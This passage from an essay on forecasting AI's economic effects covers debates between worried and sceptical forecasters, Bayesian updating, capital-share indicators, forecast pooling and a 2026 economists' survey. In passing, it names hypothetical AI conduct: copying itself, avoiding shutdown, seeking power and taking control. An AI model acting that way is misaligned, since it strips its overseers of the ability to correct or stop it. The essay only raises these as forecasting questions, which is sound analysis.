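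The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all experts in the field. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The eleven sceptics were two experts in the field and nine superforecasters, who had outstanding records at forecasting shorter-range events. For eight weeks both groups read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

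| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the groups hardly narrowed, and many participants said their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

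The participants proposed cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be relieved if years went by without one. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points on average, or roughly 5%.

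Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find better questions, but they also point out that if one question could remove most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less to begin with. The groups were also mostly uncertain about different things. The worried participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways.

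The groups agreed about a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as causing human extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

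Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't get people to switch from one reference class to the other. One reader of the project's summary thought the worried group needed longer arguments because it was predicting a departure from history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of which side needs them.

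*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, later presented the work as exploring the limits of such collaborations.

The project was about catastrophe, so it is only an analogy for disputes about distribution. Those disputes may be easier to settle, because statisticians measure incomes and wealth every year, whereas extinction can't be observed by degrees. The participants found the near-term economic effects of AI to be a weak crux for catastrophe, but those effects could be a strong crux for the question of whether workers will share the gains. However, a forecaster who thinks the world changes slowly and one who thinks AI will break the pattern would bring those different assumptions to a debate about wages too.

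People can also disagree without noticing. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other puts those chances at 90% and 20%. Similarly, two people could both give an 18% chance that AI will concentrate nearly all wealth, one because she doubts that full automation will happen and the other because he doubts that it would have that effect. With the same numbers, if full automation arrived, her estimate would rise to 90% and his only to 20%.

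### How far one observation should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI has caused a structural break in how the economy divides income between capital and labour. She then learns that the capital share has risen. She thinks a rise was 60% likely if there was a break and 30% likely if there wasn't.

Imagine a hundred economies like this one. Thirty have had a break, and the capital share rises in 18 of them. Seventy have had no break, and it rises in 21 of those. So the share rises in 39 economies, of which 18 have had a break, and her estimate should go up from 30% to 18/39, or 46%. The general rule is:

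odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation under one model divided by its chance under the other, here 60%/30% = 2. Her odds were 3 to 7, and doubling them gives 6 to 7, which is again a probability of 46%.

If the share had not risen, her estimate should have fallen to 12/61, or about 20%. A forecaster who counts a rise as evidence for a break must count the absence of a rise as evidence against one.

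A ratio of 1.2 would raise her 30% to only 34%, while a ratio of 20 would raise it to 90%. An observation that is equally likely under both models has a ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate, even if it looks dramatic in a newspaper.

Evidence can move two people in the same direction without bringing them closer together. Suppose a sceptic starts at 10% and a believer at 70%, and they agree that a rise in the capital share has a likelihood ratio of 2. Observing one rise moves them to 18% and 82%, widening the gap from 60 points to 64. After five independent observations of the same strength, they would be at 78% and 99%. Converging therefore takes several observations, and economic data of this kind may arrive only once a year.

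The disagreement is harder to settle if the two sides dispute the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. The sceptic may say that the capital share was going to rise anyway, and so keep his view. Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in the argument over whether long-range forecasting is possible, where each camp can explain away nearly any result. They want opponents to say before a study how likely each result is on their view. For example, suppose doubters give a 10% chance to experts having a substantial advantage on forecasts beyond 25 years, and optimists give it 50%. If the advantage appears, the ratio is 5, and an undecided reader should move from 50% to 83% confidence in the optimists' view. The doubters can't then claim that they expected the result.

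### Observations that could tell the two sides apart

We can apply this to the dispute over whether capital will replace labour or labour will remain a bottleneck. The last row of the table covers a related dispute over whether one AI developer could pull away from the others.

| Observation | If the break happens | If the old pattern continues | What both sides expect before then |
|---|---|---|---|
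| Capital share of income | Rises far above its old range | Stays near that range, and may fall | A moderate rise is possible |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Share of a machine's price that goes to capital, along the whole supply chain | Approaches 100% | Stays well below 100% | Well below 100% |
| Turnover among the largest fortunes | Nearly stops | Continues | New AI fortunes replace old ones |
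| Gap between the leading AI developer and the rest | Grows | Stays short | Stays short |

The last column poses a problem because both sides would expect most of what we can observe today to occur before full automation. These observations therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and do little to settle the disagreement.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* regularly reports on twelve indicators for the United States. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus used "economic singularity" for a point after which AI makes growth rise rapidly, and concluded in 2021 that it was not near. In July 2026, the lab rated two of the indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. It concluded that, overall, there was no decisive evidence yet.

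The capital share was one of the two indicators rated as strong evidence. The lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations counts as strong evidence. The capital share passed simply by continuing its long rise. The lab allows this deliberately because it regards the persistence of such a trend as evidence.

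A believer in the old trend could reply that a trend which began before modern AI should continue without it. Suppose the latest rise had a 90% chance under a break and a 75% chance if the old trend continued. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and a forecaster who had put the chance of a break at 30% should raise it to 34%. The 95th percentile can't settle this, because it shows only how surprising the reading would be if the share had stopped rising in 2010.

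Trammell and Patel give another reason to be cautious about early readings of the capital share. When new technology creates many uses for machines, the first doubling of the capital stock might barely reduce their usefulness, even if later doublings reduce it a lot. The capital share could then rise for some years even though the economy still needs workers. A share that went well above its past range of 20–40% and kept rising as capital accumulated would be much harder to reconcile with the old pattern.

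Estimating the elasticity of substitution is the most direct test, because the dispute is largely about whether it will exceed 1. Nearly all existing estimates put it below 1, as Albrecht also accepts, but they describe the past. The Stanford lab leaves it out because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. An economist has to separate firms' response to wages from their response to everything else that changed in the same years. A reliable estimate for the 2030s may not be available until the decade is over.

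The lab also leaves out the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus listed a rising ratio as a sign of the singularity, but the lab thinks the ratio would fall because each unit of capital would eventually produce so much. If both a rise and a fall count as support for a break, the ratio can't be used to test for one, which is why people should agree on predictions in advance.

Trammell, who is on the lab's team, is interested in whether capital could reproduce itself without people. The lab measures this by calculating how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. Suppose a factory sells a robot for $100. It pays $10 in wages and $60 for parts, and its owners receive $30. The parts maker pays $45 in wages and keeps $15. Capital gets three-quarters of the income inside the factory but only $45 of the $100 across the whole chain,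 so robot-making still depends heavily on workers. If capital's share of the whole chain were 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labour anywhere.

In July 2026, this measure was flat or slightly falling for American electronics, and the highest figure for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. I expect it to be more informative than the capital share of the whole economy, which could rise because of higher rents or stronger monopolies in other industries, without machines replacing anyone. However, high profits at a chip maker also raise the measure. A flat reading is only weak evidence against a future break, because both sides expect the measure to be flat until automation is far advanced.

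Using growth as a test has the same weakness. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Jones and Tonetti also expect automation to speed up growth, but remarkably slowly, because "weak links", the tasks that people still do, hold back everything else.

These views are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a day each, and machines learn, one step at a time, to do them instantly.

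| Steps done by machines | Days for the job | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | ×1 |
| 1 | 9 | ×1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | ×2 |
| 9 | 1 | ×10 |
| 10 | 0 | No limit |

Forecasters who disagree about whether the last of ten steps will be automated can still predict the same rate of progress while the first nine are being automated. The fairly ordinary growth rates of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against an eventual break from the historical trend, though they do count against forecasts that the break would have happened by now.

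Turnover among the richest takes even longer to interpret. Trammell and Patel predict that it will largely stop once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, but they offer an argument for this, not data. Until then, AI should create new fortunes, as software did, so many newcomers on a list of billionaires would be consistent with either view. The numbers are also small. Suppose 20 newcomers join a list of the richest each year now, and 10 would join if turnover halved. If newcomers arrive independently, a year with exactly 15 has about a 5% chance at the old rate and a 3% chance at the new one, so it slightly favours no change. Over ten years, the difference between about 200 newcomers and about 100 would be clear.

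The gap between AI developers is easier to observe, since researchers can test new models within weeks. The open models that Epoch AI followed were about four months behind the leaders. The lag should grow if a leader automates its research and pulls away, while people who expect rivals to keep up would predict that it stays at a few months. But it could also grow because companies stop releasing open models, or because followers can't buy enough chips. The lag is evidence about who controls AI, so it should affect a forecast of lock-in more than one about wages. An industry led by one company could still need millions of workers, and robots could replace those workers even if many companies owned the robots.

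Forecasters should be careful about treating these signals as independent. Three of the Stanford lab's four mild readings came from computing equipment, software and electricity, and a boom in building data centres could explain all three. Three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would move a forecaster from 30% to 77%, but one such signal measured three times would justify only 46%.

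Both sides also expect investment booms, because investors can invest heavily in a technology that turns out to be ordinary. The Federal Reserve (2026) suggests watching whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or start to appear in jobs and productivity. It notes that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while figures for output and the labour market show limited signs of a broad transformation.

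### Disagreements that data cannot resolve

Some claims about AI have no deadline, so they can't be proven wrong. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming, and was more certain of this than of how it would happen. By contrast, the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress in 1904 after studying coal production, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Because he gave a date, we can say that he was wrong.

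Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who don't are mostly divided by their views of history, such as how far ahead one can sensibly predict and what shape technological progress takes. They also cite Hinton's remark that the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI is temperament, and that he himself is "mildly depressed". These explanations seem right for claims with no date. But we can measure the shape of progress, even if slowly, and a forecaster who names a year and an indicator makes part of the philosophical dispute empirical.

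People can agree on the facts and still disagree because their values differ. In the invented economy where the bottom half's income rose fivefold while its share of the total halved, two people may accept the numbers, yet one may call the result a triumph and the other a failure. More data on incomes won't settle their disagreement. But if they disagree partly because one of them thinks large gaps in wealth corrupt politics, that part is factual, and data on how wealth affects politics might help.

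Values also affect how much evidence people demand. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance that a few owners will end up with nearly everything, and that a law would prevent this but do 1 unit of harm. One thinks the outcome would do 20 units of harm, so the law prevents 2 units on average and she supports it. The other thinks it would do 5 units, so the law prevents only half a unit on average and he opposes it, which others may mistake for doubt about the forecast.

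Other outcomes depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. Trammell and Patel predict extreme inequality if governments don't redistribute heavily. Suppose a forecaster thinks wealth has a 70% chance of becoming extremely concentrated without a large tax on capital and a 20% chance with one. If she thinks the tax has a 40% chance of passing, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If the tax passes, events can test only her 20% forecast. Even if wealth then stayed widely spread for a century, we wouldn't know whether Trammell and Patel were right about what would have happened without the tax.

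A forecast can also change the decision it is about. Tetlock and colleagues note that when governments fear nuclear war, some may build weapons faster and others may support disarmament. The expert who worried about South Asia and North Korea was less sure about the Middle East, partly because Israel and the United States were watching it. Iran had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. A forecaster who had given Iran a high chance of doing so scores badly on that forecast, even if warnings like his led other countries to act.

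Warnings about AI and wealth could be self-defeating in the same way. Suppose the chance of extreme concentration of wealth is 80% if nobody expects it, and that governments frightened by a widely believed forecast take measures that lower the chance by 5 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast.

| Published forecast | Actual chance after governments react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% |
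| 53% | 53% |
| 80% | 40% |

Only a forecast of about 53% turns out to be accurate. If a forecaster publishes 80%, the right figure if nobody reacts, people's reaction halves the danger and she looks like an alarmist afterwards. She may well think the reduced danger is worth looking wrong, but her record will be a poor guide to how well she understood the problem.

An optimistic forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. If voters believe that the gains from technology always spread eventually, they may not demand the laws and unions that Piketty credits with spreading them. Other forecasts help bring about what they predict. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it first, and the resulting race makes it more likely to arrive.

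Forecasters can avoid some of this by publishing a separate forecast for each policy, as in the tax example. A government that reads "70% without the tax and 20% with it" can react without making either number wrong. Somebody can then score the forecast for the policy it chose, though it would take many such forecasts from many countries to show whether the forecaster is accurate.

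## Methods for combining the evidence

A forecaster can split a forecast by theory as well as by policy. Suppose she wants to estimate the chance of narrow control, defined as fewer than a thousand people deciding what most of the world's factories, farms and computers produce in 2100. She uses the historical record to estimate a 20% chance if the old pattern holds and the economy still needs workers. If the pattern breaks and machines can replace workers in every important job, she estimates a 70% chance, based on who owns and runs AI now. These numbers are invented. She still has to combine the two estimates into one forecast.

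### Averaging over models

Model averaging weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right. If the forecaster thinks a break has a 30% chance, she calculates

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 14% + 21% = 35%

| Chance of a break | Chance of narrow control |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 70% |

Each ten-point increase in the chance of a break adds five points to the forecast. Two people who accept the estimates of 20% without a break and 70% with one, but put the chance of a break at 10% and 60%, end up 25 points apart. Victorian wages and Elon Musk's fortune are relevant to their disagreement only where they bear on whether a break is coming. They disagree about whether the economy will go on needing people, a question that also divides Trammell and Patel from Narayanan and Kapoor. At a 30% chance of a break, raising the 20% estimate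 to 30% adds seven points to the forecast, and raising the 70% estimate to 80% adds three.

Formulas that weight models by how well they fit the past can't establish the chance of a future break in a pattern. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes such formulas. One of them, the Akaike weight, is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between a model's score and the best model's score. The score is lower for a closer fit, and two points higher for every number the modeller has to estimate. A theory in which the old pattern breaks at some future date fits the past as well as a theory in which it never breaks, but it needs one extra number, the date. So Δ is 2, and the break gets a weight of 0.37/1.37, or 27%. This is close to the forecaster's 30% only by coincidence, because the formula would give the same 27% whatever caused the break,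 even an asteroid.

The forecaster therefore has to supply the 30% herself. Bunn's 1975 method, which the review describes, starts from such personal probabilities and updates them as results come in. It performs well when there is little past data. But both theories predict much the same data until automation is far advanced, so her starting probabilities could largely determine the answer for decades.

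### Pooling two people's answers

Instead of weighing two theories, the forecaster could ask two people and combine what they say. Suppose one says 20% and the other 70%. The simple average is 45%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds (1/4 and 7/3), multiplies them, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability:

√(1/4 × 7/3) = 0.76, and 0.76/1.76 = 43%

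The two rules give nearly the same result here, but they can differ a lot when one answer is extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI catastrophe, the final median was 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The simple average of those medians is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

The simple average is right when exactly one of the answers is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%, when we have no idea which to trust. Across 200 such questions, the true chance would be 1% in half and 10% in the other half. The event would then happen about 11 times, or 5.5% of the time, which matches the simple average. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose money.

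The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when both people have weighed everything they know and each knows things the other doesn't. It also gives the same result whether we pool before or after updating on new evidence, provided the evidence changes both people's odds by the same factor. Suppose both people learn something that doubles the odds of narrow control. Their answers rise from 20% and 70% to 33% and 82%, which pool to 60%. Updating the pooled 43% directly also gives 60%. With the simple average, updating first gives 58% and pooling first gives 62%. (The gap disappears if we also give more weight to the person who found the news less surprising, but then the weights are no longer equal.) On 856 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were short enough to have resolved already, the geometric mean of odds did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122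 for the simple average (lower is better).

If the 20% and the 70% come from people who are certain of opposite theories, the simple average is the better rule, but only if the theories are equally likely. Model averaging gives 45% if the chance of a break is 50%, and 43% if it is about 47%. So anyone who pools the answers is choosing a chance of a break, usually without discussing it.

Pooling also hides the reason for a disagreement. The table shows two pairs of people whose forecasts have the same average, 37.5%.

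| | Chance of a break | Narrow control if the pattern holds | Narrow control if it breaks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Walter | 60% | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Irene | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Hugh | 30% | 35% | 85% | 50% |

If the break happened, Ruth and Walter would both say 70%, but Irene and Hugh would still be 25 points apart. Evidence about automation could settle Ruth and Walter's disagreement, while Irene and Hugh would need to discuss politics to resolve theirs.

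### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*Forecast combinations* reports that equal weights, which ignore differences in forecasters' skill, have often beaten far more elaborate schemes. They have also often beaten Bates and Granger's 1969 proposal to weight forecasts in inverse proportion to their past squared errors, so that a forecast with half the average squared error of another gets twice its weight. Stock and Watson named this finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

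One explanation is that people estimate the weights badly. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights, 60% and 40%, give a combined forecast with a variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. If a forecaster works from a short record and puts 80% on the better forecast instead of 60%, the variance is 0.700. Any weight more than ten percentage points away from the best one does worse than equal weights, and she would need roughly two dozen past results before her estimated weights did better than equal weights on average.

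*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits this explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed that a simple average can outperform estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are, and that structural breaks worsen this problem. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two combinations of the same models perform measurably differently only if their weights differ by a surprisingly large amount, because errors in the models themselves matter much more than the weights. Learned weights can still do well with enough data. In a competition with 100,000 data series, a method that learned its weights from 42 features of each series came second.

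The evidence for equal weights comes from questions whose answers became known, such as next year's inflation or next month's sales, so it doesn't show that the forecaster should say 45% about narrow control. On those questions, researchers could identify and drop bad forecasts, which make the combination worse, according to the review. Averaging forecasts of the same quantity can also cancel the errors they don't share, even though their errors are often highly correlated. But the two theories about a break are rivals, and averaging them doesn't cancel whatever is wrong with the false one.

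An equally weighted average also depends on how many people rely on each kind of evidence. If a third person who relies on the old pattern joins and says 20%, the average falls from 45% to 37%, even if she has read nothing the first person hadn't.

Still, nobody should claim to have estimated the weights from a track record that doesn't exist. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that weighting people by their records can greatly improve short-range forecasts. But they call the extension to long-range questions an open problem, and they find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI researchers should get compared with superforecasters. Even the short-range records are mixed. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, one group of superforecasters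 underestimated progress by the widest margin.

### Starting from a base rate

Kahneman's advice was to start from the base rate and adjust for what is special about the case. The adjustment is easier to check in odds. The 20% base rate from past cases is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the forecaster judges that AI's ability to replace workers triples the odds of narrow control, to 3 to 4, or 43%. She then judges that strikes losing their force triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. But strikes lose their force because machines replace the workers, so she has already counted most of that effect. If it adds only a fifth to the odds once replacement is counted, she should stop at 3.6 to 4, or 47%.

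She should also adjust only for ways this case differs from past ones. Wealth was far more concentrated in nineteenth-century Britain than it is in the United States now. If her past cases include industrial Britain, the base rate already reflects some of the effect of concentrated wealth, so raising the forecast because a few people own so much would count that part of the effect twice.

This method suits changes of degree, such as weaker unions or a faster technology. Model averaging is better when the base rate may not apply at all, because it requires the forecaster to estimate how likely that is.

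### Giving recent data more weight

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding data from before a change in the economy can make forecasts worse. The old data bias the forecast because they describe a process that no longer exists, but including them can also make it less noisy.

Suppose the average growth rate of wages changed four years ago by d percentage points, and growth in any one year varies around the average with a standard deviation of two points. The forecaster wants to estimate the new average. If she uses m years from before the change as well as the four since, her expected squared error is

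(d × m/(m + 4))² + 4/(m + 4)

The left-hand term is the bias from the old data, and the right-hand term is the noise.

| Data used | Error if the average changed by 1 point | Error if it changed by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Four years since the change | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plus four years from before | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Plus sixteen years from before | 0.84 | 5.96 |

A forecaster does best with as many years of data from before a change as from after it if the change was small, but should use none of the earlier data if it was large. Pesaran and Timmermann reach the same conclusion in a more general setting, where old data are most useful when the change was small or recent, or when the data have become noisier since. Because forecasters rarely know the date and size of a change, Pesaran and Timmermann also propose averaging forecasts that start from different dates. When changes are fairly small,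 they expect this to work better than choosing one starting date.

Even a good estimate of an old average can mislead after a break, when the average suddenly changes. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, assume that every economic model is wrong in some unknown way and that averages sometimes jump without warning. They look for forecasting methods that stay more accurate after such jumps. Suppose the capital share averaged 33% for decades and then settled at 40%. A model that expects half of any gap from the old average to close within a year would predict 36.5% every year, which is 3.5 points too low. Predicting last year's figure would give the right answer. But if the share had jumped to 40% for one year and then returned to 33%, the model would have missed by 3.5 points and the simple prediction by seven.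 Protection against breaks therefore reduces accuracy when no break has happened. In *Forecasting with Breaks* (2006), Clements and Hendry tested forecasts of British unemployment after three historical crises.

These methods help a forecaster who suspects that a break has already begun. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that she knows no further break will come before the date of her forecast. For narrow control in 2100, the break that matters may not have happened yet, and no weighting of past data can reveal it.

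### Planning for scenarios

Some planners prefer not to quantify the break, and instead describe several futures and look for policies that work tolerably well in each. The table shows the total harm under three responses to the danger of narrow control, in invented units and including the cost of the policy. A policy's regret in a given future is its extra harm compared with the best policy for that future.

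| Policy | Harm if the pattern holds | Harm if it breaks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 4 | 30 | 22 |
| Outside auditors and a stand-by tax on capital | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Public ownership of large data centres | 20 | 8 | 16 |

Auditors and a stand-by tax are never the best choice in hindsight, but always close to it. A planner who wants to avoid large regrets can choose them without estimating the chance of a break. They also cause the least harm on average if that chance is between 10% and about 78%. Below that range, doing nothing causes less harm, and above it, public ownership does. Ruth, who puts the chance at 10%, would be indifferent between this policy and doing nothing, while Walter, who puts it at 60%, would prefer this policy. They could therefore agree on it even though their forecasts differ.

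Sarma and colleagues argue for this kind of planning in the RAND review, published in April 2026. Nobody has a track record in predicting artificial general intelligence, because it hasn't arrived. Experts with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data, and important decisions may have to be made before the evidence shows who is right. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. The review recommends treating AI forecasts the same way, by asking how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when one of them will arrive.

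It divides policies into those worth adopting in any future, such as having government experts who can test AI systems, and those that make sense only under certain assumptions about timing. It also suggests signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research, but warns against automatic responses to them.

Sarma and colleagues don't reject probabilities. They think trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value, and they want forecasters to estimate how a policy would change the chance of an outcome. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the human researchers checked and revised it. It brings together other people's forecasts, so its case for scenarios is an argument rather than new evidence.)

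The weakness of planning without probabilities is that somebody still has to decide which futures to include. Adding a future in which only public ownership prevents disaster may change which policy has the smallest regret, however unlikely that future is. Calling a scenario plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability. Sarma and colleagues recognise the related danger that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

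### Errors that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The richest Americans' share of wealth has risen since about 1980, and rich Americans have a good deal of political influence. A forecaster may treat these as independent reasons to expect narrow control, each of which doubles the odds, and move from 20% to 50%. But if past influence produced the trend by keeping taxes on capital low and unions weak, as Krugman's argument implies, then someone who knew who had held power would have expected the wealth share to rise whether or not narrow control lay ahead. The correct estimate would then be 33%, because the trend adds nothing to the evidence from influence.

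Optimists can also double-count evidence when they cite American wages after 1947. If strong unions pushed wages up, as Baker thinks, then the unions and the wages count as one reason for hope, not two.

Treating experts who agree as independent is a similar mistake, since many of them read the same papers. If ten equally accurate forecasts have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82% of the variance of a single forecast, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. *Forecast combinations* suggests mixing different types of model and different sources of information.

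Forecasters also combine answers to different questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging these gives a date around 2081, which is not a forecast of either event. The same problem would arise if our forecaster took her 20% from a study of who owns wealth and her 70% from a study of coups.

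A calculation with two theories also leaves out other possibilities, such as AI systems taking control themselves or a war leaving no world economy to control. Suppose the forecaster reserves 10% for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and reduces the old pattern to 63% and the break to 27%. Those two theories contribute 31.5 percentage points. The unknown possibilities could add zero to ten points, so the answer lies between about 32% and 42%.

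That range still treats the other inputs as exact. If the chance of a break could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the 20% anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the 70% anywhere from 50% to 85%, the forecast could be as low as 14% or as high as 63%. A forecaster with a range this wide can still give a number, but reporting 35.2% would claim knowledge she doesn't have. If she finds a 10% and a 50% chance of a break equally believable, she should use 30%, and her forecast is still 35%. Because of her doubt, she should be ready to change that forecast substantially when new evidence arrives.

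### A procedure

The methods fit together, and a forecaster can use most of them on one question. Applied to narrow control, the steps are:

1. Define the outcome and the date. She asks whether fewer than a thousand people will decide what most of the world's productive capacity makes in 2100. Living standards and shares of wealth get forecasts of their own.
2. List the theories and leave room for others. She has the old pattern, the break, and 10% for anything else.
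3. Take a base rate for the old pattern. In two of her ten past cases, control ended up in a few hands, so she starts at 20%. Wealth was concentrated in those cases too, so she makes no adjustment for that.
4. Forecast the break from its mechanisms. Past cases are little help, so she asks who would own the machines, whether rivals could check them, and whether governments would still need their citizens. She settles on 70%.
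5. Estimate the chance of a break in parts. She gives full automation by 2100 a 50% chance, a little above what the survey median of 2116 implies. If it comes, she thinks there is a 60% chance that no important work will depend on people. Multiplying gives 30%.
6. Combine the theories. The old pattern and the break contribute 31.5 points. She has no idea what the remaining 10% would bring, so she gives it the same chance of narrow control as the rest, and the total is 35%.
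7. Look for evidence that she has used twice. The present ownership of AI affects only the 70%. If she also doubled the odds at the end because a few people own AI, the forecast would jump to 52% for no good reason.
8. Change the inputs one at a time. With the chance of a break at 10% or 60%, the forecast is about 25% or 50%, a bigger change than she gets from the plausible range of any other input. She publishes "about 35%, mostly depending on whether a break comes", along with the inputs.
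9. Compare the forecast with the decision. Auditors and a stand-by tax are the best choice for any chance of a break between 10% and 78%, so she can recommend them without refining the 30%.
10. Write down what would change her mind. She decides in advance that a steep rise in capital's share of a robot's price, counted along the whole supply chain, would be 3.5 times as likely if a break were coming. If she sees one, the chance of a break goes from 30% to 60%, and her forecast from 35% to about 50%.

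## What economists and forecasters predict for AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026 about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most of the results combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 AI experts. The paper's co-authors include Philip Trammell, who argues alongside Patel that full automation would lead to extreme inequality.

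The survey took respondents about eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% finished, and just two of the 69 economists who took part came from their list of well-known economists. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little, but it can't correct for any difference in outlook between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who aren't.

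### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey describes three scenarios for AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

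AI counts as having an ability only if it can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI, and the instructions warned that laws or social norms might delay its use.

Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match for the world. They then forecast each economic outcome under each scenario and gave an overall forecast. The inequality question was worded as "the fraction of the national wealth owned by the top 10% wealthiest individuals", but the details showed that this meant households.

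On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The next table shows their median forecasts for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Economists' forecasts for 2050 | Latest figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth share of the top 10% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
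| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57% | 55% | 58.3% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

The average household in the top tenth now has about 22 times as much wealth as the average household in the rest of the country. The ratio would rise to 27 if the top tenth held 75% of the wealth, and to 36 if it held 80%.

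The other groups expect similar things, except that AI experts forecast faster growth and superforecasters forecast less concentrated wealth.

| Rapid scenario | Average chance | Wealth share of the top 10%, 2050 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 80% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 80% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 75% | 4.0% | 55% |
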